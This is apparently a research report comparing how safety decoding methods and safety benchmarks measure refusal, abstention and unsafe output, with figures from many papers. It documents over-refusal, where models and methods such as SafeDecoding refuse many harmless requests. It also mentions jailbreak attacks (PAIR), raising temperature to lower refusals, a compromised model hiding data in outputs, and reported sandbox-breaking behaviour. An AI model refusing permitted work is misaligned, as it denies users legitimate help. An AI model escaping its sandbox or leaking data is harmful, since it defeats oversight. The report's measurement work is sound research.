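HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are collections of prompts, many of them harmful, that researchers use to train and test safety. Einbinder and colleagues ran each method at five strengths on 500 prompts and plotted the results as curves. All the methods used the same estimated values. To measure how much a response had changed, they calculated the similarity between vectors representing the meaning of the original and the new response.

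At a given level of safety, the filter's responses were the most similar to the originals on both datasets. All methods traded safety against helpfulness about equally well, though the filter was sometimes slightly better. On PKU-SafeRLHF it had no advantage in helpfulness.

For HH-RLHF, the researchers also drew separate curves for prompts where the original response was safe and prompts where it was unsafe. The filter did about as well as the other methods when the original was unsafe. When it was safe, the other methods lost similarity, helpfulness and even some safety, while the filter showed no significant loss. The filter's advantage on this dataset therefore comes from leaving safe responses alone.

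The paper's appendix reports the filter's own rates in more detail. Without it, the safe rate was 84% on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

| α | HH-RLHF, safe | HH-RLHF, unchanged | HH-RLHF, helpful | BeaverTails, safe | BeaverTails, unchanged | BeaverTails, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 50.0% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 63.6% | 47.5% | 85.5% | 69.2% | 55.5% |
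| 45% | 93.5% | 44.2% | 45.0% | 90.0% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 31.4% | 43.0% | 92.5% | 31.0% | 51.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 12.8% | 42.0% | 95.0% | 15.0% | 47.0% |

At α = 5%, where the filter is least intrusive, it does not measurably improve safety. At α = 45% on HH-RLHF, it raises the safe rate by 9.5 points but changes 56% of responses. Only 16% of responses were unsafe without it, so at least 40% of all responses were safe ones that the filter changed, or about four for each safe response it added.

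In the first row (α = 5% on HH-RLHF), the filter changed 16.8% of all responses, but surprisingly the safe rate stayed the same. Safe responses can account for only about 4 points of that change, so the filter must also have changed roughly 13 of the 16 points of unsafe responses. It apparently catches most unsafe responses even at this setting, but often replaces them with other unsafe ones. The standard error of the safe rate is almost 3 points, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

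The judge model that labelled the training data also graded the results, so the safety gains may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 sampled responses. The comparison between methods is less affected because they all used the same network.

### Why altered safe outputs play the part of abstentions

A steering method has an abstention rate of zero, so its safe-delivery rate, conditional safe rate and non-unsafe rate are equal. For the filter at α = 45% on HH-RLHF, each is 93.5%. These rates don't account for the 56% of responses that the filter changed. The same rates would be an excellent result for an abstaining sampler, because it would be safe without withholding anything.

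Abstaining samplers reduce risk by withholding outputs, while steering methods alter them. Both also affect some outputs that would have been safe, because neither can identify the unsafe ones exactly. The share of safe outputs that a steering method alters is therefore the counterpart of the share that an abstaining sampler withholds.

A withheld answer is worth nothing to the user, while an altered one may be as good as the original or better. But an altered answer may also fail to address the question. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the filtered model gave advice on jewelry appraisal, which the judge rated as safe. Altering a response can also make a safe one unsafe, which abstaining can't do. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unmodified model declined and suggested safer topics, whereas the filtered model began to describe what they consist of.

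The helpfulness figures in the table can't measure how much the filter damages good answers. Under the judge's instructions, help with a crime counts as helpful, while refusals and safe substitutes count as unhelpful, so a method that prevents harmful answers will usually score lower even if it leaves every good answer intact. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness fell by 5 points between α = 5% and α = 45% while the safe rate rose by 10.5, so lost help with harmful requests could explain the whole decline. The curves for prompts with safe original responses are better evidence, and they show that the filter did little damage on those prompts.

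### Temperature also changes refusals

A user can make a model refuse less often just by changing its *temperature*. This common setting raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 2, two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% shift to 75% and 25%. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

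Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, compared refusals under greedy decoding and sampling in seven open models. They used 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, about half of which a model should refuse. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each prompt at several temperatures. Three judge models labelled the responses by majority vote.

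At T = 2, the models still refused 91.9% of these prompts on average. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on the WildJailbreak prompts, where it had kept 94.5% of its refusals at T = 1. Repeated sampling widens the difference between T = 1 and T = 2. At T = 2, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of refused prompts, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 15.6%, compared with 3.2% at T = 1.

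Some of these lost refusals are improvements, because greedy decoding also refuses some harmless prompts. On prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only about 1% of the samples at T = 2 were harmful.

Temperature changes the wording of refusals even more than their number. Howard and colleagues took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding and classified the model's sampled responses to them.

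| Type of response | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The judge panel found that refusals fell by about 3 points, whereas searching only for standard refusal openings would have shown a drop of 25 points.

Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy, a program that starts a greedy response and compares it with a list of typical refusal openings. If the text departs from all of them, which usually takes only a few tokens, the program discards it and samples a new response at the chosen temperature. Otherwise it completes the refusal and returns it. At T = 2, this raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. Requests that the model didn't refuse took 2% to 4% longer, and at least 98.1% of them went through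 ordinary sampling.

Like the value filter, this method is designed to change as few responses as possible, but it also preserves mistaken refusals. On the JailbreakBench prompts, it raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma-4-E4B refused from 94.1% to 96.8%, but lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 76.6% to 68.5%.

Comparisons between samplers have to use the same temperature and the same *truncation*, the rule that excludes very improbable tokens. In a pilot run with Llama-3.1-8B's default truncation, 99.97% of responses at temperature 2 were garbled. Most people would count garbled text as neither a safe answer nor an abstention. Howard and colleagues used a different truncation rule for this model in the main experiments.

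### SafeDecoding and later findings

SafeDecoding, a steering method from 2024, was designed to resist jailbreaks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and uses this *expert* to steer the original model. Among the tokens that both models rank highly, each gets the score

p + α(p′ − p)

where p is its probability under the original model, p′ its probability under the expert, and α the strength (unrelated to the α of the value filter). With α = 3, a token with a probability of 2% under the original and 30% under the expert scores 0.86. One with 40% and 25% scores −0.05. SafeDecoding applies this only to the first few tokens, because they largely determine whether a model refuses.

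Howard and colleagues compared it with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B at T = 2, steering the first two tokens.

| Prompts | Rate | Ordinary sampling | Refusal-gated decoding | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests refused | 86.3% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmless requests answered | 88.1% | 86.4% | 33.9% |
| XSTest | Harmful requests refused | 91.3% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
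| XSTest | Harmless requests answered | 88.5% | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests refused | 71.9% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | 93.0% | 91.9% | 70.9% |

SafeDecoding ranks first on harmful requests and last on harmless ones in all three sets. On JailbreakBench, its refusal rate on harmful requests is 13 percentage points higher than that of ordinary sampling, and its answer rate on harmless requests is 54 points lower. On the JailbreakBench prompts that the model normally answers, it replaces most answers with short refusals, which is the only reason it appears about three times as fast as ordinary sampling.

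The test may underestimate SafeDecoding because the available expert was a version of Llama 3, while the model it steered was Llama 3.1. No compatible experts existed for the other models.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* when they used a smaller expert to reduce computation. They steered a model of 13 billion parameters with a fine-tuned one of 1.1 billion. Strong steering badly reduced the larger model's performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and weak steering didn't make it safe enough. The small model often fails to rank the large model's best tokens highly, so the rule discards them.

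The program measures how often the two models agree. It relies mainly on the large model when agreement is high and gives the small expert more influence when agreement is low. Consensus sampling also treats disagreement as a warning sign, but it responds by abstaining. Because this program shifts toward the small expert instead, it works only if that expert is the safe model.

### Guarantees against wrong answers

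Other methods sample complete answers first and then decide what to release. They typically deal with factual questions or maths problems, where the error to avoid is a wrong answer. For example, a program might have a model solve each problem 20 times, with a separate chain of reasoning each time, and release the most common final answer only if its share of the 20 answers reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the program abstains.

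Conformal calibration can set this threshold too:

1. Run the program on 1,000 held-out problems with known solutions, and record the vote share and whether the answer was right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the problems on which the program would have released a wrong answer.
3. To allow wrong answers on at most 5% of problems, choose the lowest threshold at which this count stays at or below 49. (Fifty would be 5% of 1,000, but the new problem counts as one more possible error.)

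If new problems resemble the held-out ones, the program has at most a 5% chance of releasing a wrong answer to a new problem. This probability is measured over all runs, including those that end in abstention, so it corresponds to the unsafe-delivery rate. A program that always abstains therefore meets the guarantee.

Suppose the chosen threshold releases 400 right answers and 49 wrong ones. The error rate over all problems is 4.9%, but 49 of the 449 released answers are wrong, which is 10.9%. Someone who reads "at most 5% wrong" as referring to the answers they receive will underestimate the error rate by a factor of about two.

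Guaranteeing a low error rate among released answers alone is harder. The calibration relies on the fact that raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers released. But raising it can increase their share of the released answers, if it removes a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Methods that control this share therefore usually rely on confidence limits for a proportion, and they may have to abstain much more often.

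*SAFER* (ICLR 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, for open-ended questions. It uses held-out questions to calculate how many answers it must sample for at least one to be correct often enough. If no number below a fixed maximum is enough, it abstains. It then removes answers that look unreliable, using a second calibrated threshold that limits how often correct answers are removed.

The first limit applies to all questions that the method handles with the calibrated number of draws. The second applies only to questions for which the draws include a correct answer. If each limit is 10%, the final set lacks a correct answer at most 19% of the time, because 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. A set counts as a success if it includes a correct answer, even if it also includes wrong ones, so the user may still end up with a wrong answer.

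Neither SAFER nor the voting program controls harmful content. Both would count accurate instructions for making a poison as correct and a harmless mistake about a date as an error. One could calibrate them with safety labels instead, but only for harms that someone can recognise in the held-out examples.

### Putting steering and abstaining methods in one table

Comparing steering and abstaining methods by their safe and abstention rates will favour the steering methods, because the abstention rate counts every withheld output but no altered ones. There are two ways to correct this.

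One approach is to let every method abstain. The value filter could most naturally do so at step 4, when none of the 40 candidates has passed, by returning ⊥ instead of the least bad token. Einbinder and colleagues report how often responses reach this step, which gives the resulting abstention rates.

| α | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
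| 45% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 85% | 68.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The published figures only limit the possible range for how many of these responses were unsafe. At α = 45% on HH-RLHF, the version that abstains would have an unsafe-delivery rate between 2.0% and 6.5% and a safe-delivery rate between 89.0% and 93.5%. Counting the safe, unsafe and empty results in a rerun would give the exact rates. This correction still leaves out the safe responses that the filter alters without reaching step 4, and there are far more of those at this setting.

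The other correction is to measure how much quality those responses lose. At α = 45% on HH-RLHF, the filter alters about 40% of all responses even though they were already safe, while the safe-delivery rate rises by 9.5 points. If the altered responses lose a quarter of their usefulness on average, the loss is about 10 points, which cancels the gain in useful safe answers. If they lose a twentieth, the loss is only about 2 points. Human raters could measure the actual loss by comparing, blind, the original and altered responses to prompts where the original was safe.

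## Which prompts should the rates be measured on?

SafeDecoding refused nearly all of the harmful JailbreakBench requests, but also about two thirds of the harmless ones. A single refusal rate over both halves would be about 83%. Refusing is right for harmful requests and wrong for harmless ones, so an abstention rate over a mixed set of prompts doesn't show how often the abstentions were correct.

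It also moves with the mix. If h is the share of harmful prompts, then

abstention rate = h × (rate on harmful prompts) + (1 − h) × (rate on harmless prompts)

Suppose one sampler abstains on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, a second abstains at random half the time, and a third abstains on 5% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones.

| Sampler | Abstains on harmful prompts | Abstains on harmless prompts | Overall rate, half harmful | Overall rate, 1% harmful |
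|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 95% | 5% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 5% | 95% | 50% | 94.1% |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, the three samplers are indistinguishable. When only 1% of requests are harmful, they differ a great deal, but even the selective sampler's abstentions are mostly mistakes. It abstains on 590 of 10,000 requests (5.9%), and 495 of those 590 are harmless.

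The unsafe-delivery rate shifts in the same way. A sampler that returns something unsafe on 3% of harmful prompts, and never on harmless ones, has a rate of 1.5% on the even mix and 0.03% on the other. If a paper gives its rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts, readers can calculate the overall rates for their own traffic.

### Prompt sets for harm

HarmBench (2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, according to the description quoted in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, uses 400 of them. About half are direct requests, a quarter place the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two judge models rate each response on a five-point scale.

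Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the leaderboard's results for 81 models. They counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating. On average, the models passed 67% of the prompts in HarmBench and 92% to 94% in three other sets, including the harmful half of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues call those three sets saturated because almost every model passes almost every prompt.

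HarmBench scores still differ between models, but it is less clear which abilities the differences reflect. When Stewart and colleagues tried to predict which model would pass which prompt, giving each model a single refusal ability worked clearly worse than giving it three, one each for direct, contextual and copyright prompts. Two models can therefore reach the same score in very different ways. A model that passes 40% of the copyright prompts and 95% of the rest scores about 81%, as does a model that passes 95% of the copyright prompts and 77% of the rest. Most people worried about weapons or cybercrime would much prefer the first model.

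AdvBench (2023) is a list of 520 explicit harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the first 100 requests. Every model scored 100% safe when the request was stated openly in a short prompt. The scoring was lenient, since only responses with the judge's highest harm score counted as unsafe and partial help passed. Even so, AdvBench evidently can't rank models like these.

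AdvBench barely ranks weaker models. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned small open models on a few hundred safety examples. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on ordinary refusals complied with 2% of AdvBench requests but had a 25% failure rate on HarmBench. Someone who tested it only on AdvBench would think it needed little more safety training.

StrongREJECT differs from both in how it scores a response. Its prompts are detailed questions with checkable answers, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reserves the full score for specific information that answers the whole question. The grading prompt, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), has a judge model decide whether the response is a refusal, then rate how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. StrongREJECT scores quality as well as refusal because jailbreaks that get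 past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse, so earlier evaluators overstated how well jailbreaks work.

The StrongREJECT score therefore measures how useful a response would be to someone with bad intentions. A vague reply can score low without being a refusal, so the score can't be used to calculate an abstention rate. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts but counts every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Under that rule, six small reasoning models refused between 33% and 74% of the 313 prompts before any extra safety training, so the set is far from saturated for models of that size.

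*Safety for Whom?* (2026) handles this better by using two judges on the same HarmBench and StrongREJECT responses, one for unsafe content and one for refusals, so the two rates stay separate.

Rewording harmful prompts may not be enough to make them informative again for the strongest models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates an older safety benchmark and gives 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive reply and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00 on both the old and the new English prompts, while the other models range from 0.17 to 0.89 across all languages. A program that refused everything would also score 1.00, so distinguishing good judgment from blanket refusal requires harmless prompts.

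### Prompt sets for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. All of them sound risky, such as questions about killing time or about stealing a car in a video game. It also includes 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by a few words, to catch models that answer everything. Röttger and colleagues didn't intend the unsafe questions as a full safety test.

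The responses were sorted by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, or 16 questions, 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A set with fewer such questions would have given GPT-4 a full refusal rate close to zero.

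XSTest is too small to detect small differences in refusal rate, since a rate near 6% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Each prompt is a single English sentence, and any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, even if the answer is wrong.

*OR-Bench* (2024) uses a larger but less carefully made set of prompts. It defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. An automated pipeline generates its prompts, about 80,000 in the large version. Having that many makes sampling error negligible but doesn't correct labeling errors. If 2% of the prompts labeled harmless were actually harmful, a model that refused only those would have a measured over-refusal rate of 2%.

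*FalseReject* (2025) contains 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Several language models generated them through an adversarial process meant to make the prompts harder. In its tests of 29 models, over-refusal was common. Part of the collection is training data, so a good result means less for a model trained on it or on similar data.

Results on these sets can disagree completely for the same models. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two base models on several safety datasets, including WildJailbreak (262,000 examples) and their own LIS (2,400 examples).

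| Base model | Training data | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | WildJailbreak | 6.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | LIS | 34.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | WildJailbreak | 6.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LIS | 18.8% | 8.9% |

With both base models, WildJailbreak wins easily on XSTest and loses badly on FalseReject, so a paper that used only one of these sets would reach the opposite conclusion from a paper that used only the other. Li and colleagues modelled their prompt generation method on FalseReject's, which may explain part of LIS's success there.

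None of these sets resembles ordinary traffic, because their prompts are meant to provoke mistaken refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but only 2.8% of the prompts in BOLD, a set of mostly neutral text openings from Wikipedia. Using the OR-Bench figure in the formula at the start of this section would greatly overstate how often the model refuses users' requests. A realistic estimate needs at least three groups of prompts: harmful, harmless but risky-sounding, and ordinary.

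### Do models that refuse more do less harm?

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both kinds of failure in 21 open models. A judge model labelled each response a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which also includes a few hundred harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
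| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B show the usual trade-off between caution and helpfulness, but Qwen-2.5-7B and Airavata don't. Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both measures. Airavata, a Hindi model, refuses two fifths of the harmless prompts and still gives unsafe answers to one in nine harmful prompts.

Across all the models, Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.03 between the two rates, and conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts carries essentially no information about how it handles harmful ones. I think that goes too far, because without one model, Airavata, the correlation in the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.38. With so few models this could still be chance, but it is consistent with a moderate trade-off. Even if there is a trade-off, exceptions like Qwen-2.5-7B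 are enough reason to measure both rates.

The audit's XSTest figures need correcting before they are compared with those in other papers. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on safe prompts is given as 4.22%, which isn't a possible share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. It equals 19 out of 450, and all the other XSTest rates in the audit are multiples of 1/450, so the researchers apparently divided by the total number of safe and unsafe prompts. If so, the model refused 19 of 250 safe prompts, or 7.6%. The audit's two judge models agreed almost perfectly about refusals but poorly about unsafe compliance, so the right-hand column above is less certain.

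Comparing versions of one model that differ only in safety training is more informative than comparing different models, whose results can differ for many reasons. Fu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and two safety-tuned variants of it, SafePATH and STAR-1. The original refused 1.6% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, while SafePATH refused 41.2% and STAR-1 refused 36.4%. Both variants became much safer on openly harmful requests, so testing only on those requests would have shown the improvement but not the increase in refusals of safe prompts.

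The tradeoff isn't always so severe. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on safety examples alone, on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and on a mixture.

| Training data | Average unsafe rate | Average over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Over-refusal examples only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 27.7% |

The mixture halved over-refusal compared with safety examples alone, and added about two points to the unsafe rate. Kim and Kim got a similar improvement by deleting the stock refusal sentence from each training response and keeping the explanation of why the request was harmful. Their Llama model then answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 39%. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second set.

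### F1 scores

Some papers fold the two sides into one number, the F1 score. Chen and colleagues treat refusing a harmful request as the desired detection. *Recall* is then the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *precision* is the share of its refusals that fall on harmful requests. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With r for the refusal rate on harmful requests, f for the rate on harmless ones and h for the harmful share, this becomes

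F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × (1 − h)/h)

The last term depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues used the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so 38.5% of their prompts were harmful. They compared their training method, PreSafe, with two others. The table shows their results for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, along with the values the formula gives for other mixes at the same refusal rates.

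| Method | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | F1, 38.5% harmful (published) | F1, 10% harmful | F1, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.8% | 49.4% | 61.0% | 45% | 11% |
| SafeChain | 1.0% | 47.1% | 63.4% | 60% | 38% |
| R2D | 37.2% | 94.2% | 74.3% | 36% | 5% |
| PreSafe | 8.8% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 69% | 18% |

R2D drops from second place to last once harmful requests fall to 10% of all requests. PreSafe leads until they fall below roughly 6%, when SafeChain overtakes it. The ranking changes even though each model behaves the same way, because when harmful requests are rare, even a modest refusal rate on harmless ones produces far more wrong refusals than correct ones.

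SafeChain's refusal rate of 47.1% may be a mistake, because the same paper also gives 47.1% as SafeChain's attack success rate on these prompts. In each of the other three rows, the two rates add up to 100%. If SafeChain's true refusal rate is 52.9%, its F1 on the last mix is 42%, and the order still reverses.

Refusing every prompt scores well on this measure. On the published mix, a program that did so would have an F1 of 56%, higher than the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model's 48.4%. Kim and Kim avoid this by treating compliance with harmless prompts as the positive response, but that favors answering everything instead. On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a program that always refuses scores 67% if refusal is the positive response and zero if compliance is, and a program that always answers scores the reverse. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper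 states which response it treats as positive.

Li and colleagues use another version, in which recall is one minus the average unsafe rate and what they call "precision" is one minus the average over-refusal rate. Each rate is measured within one kind of prompt, so the mix of prompt types doesn't affect the result, but the choice of benchmarks does. With Llama 3.1, LIS beats WildJailbreak on average "precision" across five over-refusal sets by 0.8 points. It would lose by 28 points on XSTest alone and win by 38 on FalseReject alone. For the same reason, *Safety for Whom?* recommends comparing averages only when they cover the same component sets.

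Any single score also implicitly weighs harmful answers against needless refusals. With F1, their relative weight depends on the mix of prompts, which few readers will think to check.

### What Anthropic reports

AI developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the two kinds of request separately. According to its summary, the model rarely refused benign requests. The model's "harmless response rate" in single exchanges was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. This seems to be a non-unsafe rate, which counts both refusals and harmless answers as good.

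The results for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, show why the separation matters. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. The tests did not include the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

Those safeguards trigger at different rates in different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers that block certain cybersecurity and biology requests, including some benign ones. They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

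Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's November 2026 figures for the reduction in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2: about 55% overall, 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The figures come from early testing in Anthropic's products and don't show how many blocks were justified. If there were 1,000 blocks before, 100 of them correct, a fall to 450 could mean that 550 false alarms disappeared, or that 500 false alarms and 50 correct blocks did. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would favour the first explanation, but confirming it requires labelled prompts.

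A block also isn't necessarily an abstention. When Fable's classifiers stop a request, Anthropic serves a response from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. That response may be a refusal, a weaker answer or a good one. The system withholds Fable's output but still returns a response, so its abstention rate as defined in this report could be zero.

### No standard set for samplers that return nothing

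No standard benchmark appears to exist for samplers that may return ⊥. Cui and colleagues used HarmBench and AdvBench only to build their simulated distributions, and didn't compare harmful with harmless requests.

The image test by Kalai and colleagues doesn't fit that division. Its requests are innocent, and the danger comes from what a compromised model adds to the output. If consensus sampling abstains, the user loses an image that may have been fine or may have carried a hidden card number. Under the scoring used for over-refusal sets, every such abstention would be an error. To judge an abstention fairly, an experimenter would have to know what the sampler would otherwise have returned, which is possible if the experimenter plants the harm.

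Harmful-prompt sets could mislead in the other direction, by understating how often a sampler abstains on harmless requests. Consensus sampling readily returns a stock refusal that its models share, so it might rarely abstain on HarmBench-style prompts. But it could abstain nearly every time on a harmless request for a long essay, where the models' output distributions overlap very little.

The length of the answer therefore matters as much as the topic. A suitable set would need harmless tasks with answers from a single word to several pages, and a rule for scoring empty results (⊥). XSTest's labels and StrongREJECT's grading questions both assume there is a reply. If researchers passed ⊥ to a judge model, the measured abstention rate would depend on how the judge labeled it.

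## What does either rate hide when it is reported alone?

Even with good prompts and accurate labels, one of the two rates isn't very informative without the other. A sampler that always abstains has a perfect non-unsafe rate, and one that never abstains has a perfect abstention rate of zero. Both are easy to build. Consensus sampling abstains every time when R = 0, and it always returns the output of a randomly chosen model when s = k.

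*Designing for Doubt* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents that can pause before acting, defines a safety rate, the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent blocks or pauses, and a usability rate, the share of safe scenarios that it completes without needless friction. An agent that blocks everything scores 100% on safety and 0% on usability, so the safety rate alone would hide its failure to complete any safe scenario. The proposal also measures the share of blocks in which the agent names the unmet condition. Consensus sampling would score zero on this measure because it gives no reason when it abstains by returning ⊥.

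Milder versions of the problem appear in published results. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with scientific agents built on them. Some tests used direct harmful requests, and others used PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Model and type of request | System | Refusal rate | Harmful answers |
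|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, direct | Model alone | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna, direct | DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5, PAIR | Model alone | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5, PAIR | CACTUS | 8% | 60% |

Refusals fell to between 8% and 9% in both comparisons. Harmful answers rose thirtyfold with CACTUS and stayed rare with DrugAgent, so the fall in refusals alone tells a reader nothing about which agent became dangerous. (The drop from 2.7% to 1.3% is probably noise, since it could be as little as four harmful answers against two in 150 attempts.)

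### Withholding outputs at random

Discarding outputs at random raises the non-unsafe rate without making the delivered outputs any safer. For example, a sampler that produces unsafe outputs 10% of the time can reach a non-unsafe rate of 99% by answering a random one in ten requests.

Consensus sampling abstains more often on long answers, even if nobody intends it to, because the models overlap less on them. If long answers are no more dangerous than short ones, these abstentions are effectively random with respect to safety.

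*RefusalBench* (2026) found that models can refuse biology prompts often without distinguishing those they should refuse from those they should answer. It scores refusals with Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts it should answer. Random refusals give a J of zero at any refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the models tested and a J near zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

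A model can have a J near zero because it refuses at random or because it refuses almost everything that mentions a pathogen. In either case, its refusals give almost no information about which requests are dangerous, yet a ranking by refusal rate would still put it at the top.

### Users who ask again

People who get an empty result tend to try again. If a user sends the same prompt up to m times and stops at the first output, consensus sampling behaves exactly as it would in one call with mR rounds. By the earlier formula, the chance of still having nothing is then (1 − Z)^(mR), and the chance of having received something unsafe is

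[1 − (1 − Z)^(mR)] × q*(U)

where q*(U) is the unsafe share of delivered outputs. Suppose that a round succeeds 10% of the time, that 5% of delivered outputs are unsafe, and that R is 1.

| Calls the user is willing to make | Still no output | Received an unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 12% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The provider would find unsafe outputs in 0.5% of logged calls, however persistent its users are. This per-call unsafe-delivery rate is also the risk to a user who gives up after one call. A user who retries until the sampler returns an output faces the conditional unsafe rate, which is 5%. The conditional rate is the per-call rate divided by the coverage, so the ratio between them is largest for the samplers that abstain most.

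Retries weaken the guarantee in the same way. If a developer chooses R = 1 to get the strictest bound but users retry nine times, R is effectively 10, and the limit on leaked information rises from one bit to about 3.5 bits.

Retrying can reduce abstentions only if each call makes fresh random draws, and it won't help if a classifier blocks the request every time. An average abstention rate of 50% could mean that the sampler abstains half the time on every prompt, so a second try would halve the abstentions, or that it always abstains on half the prompts, so retrying would change nothing. Researchers need to run each prompt more than once to tell these cases apart.

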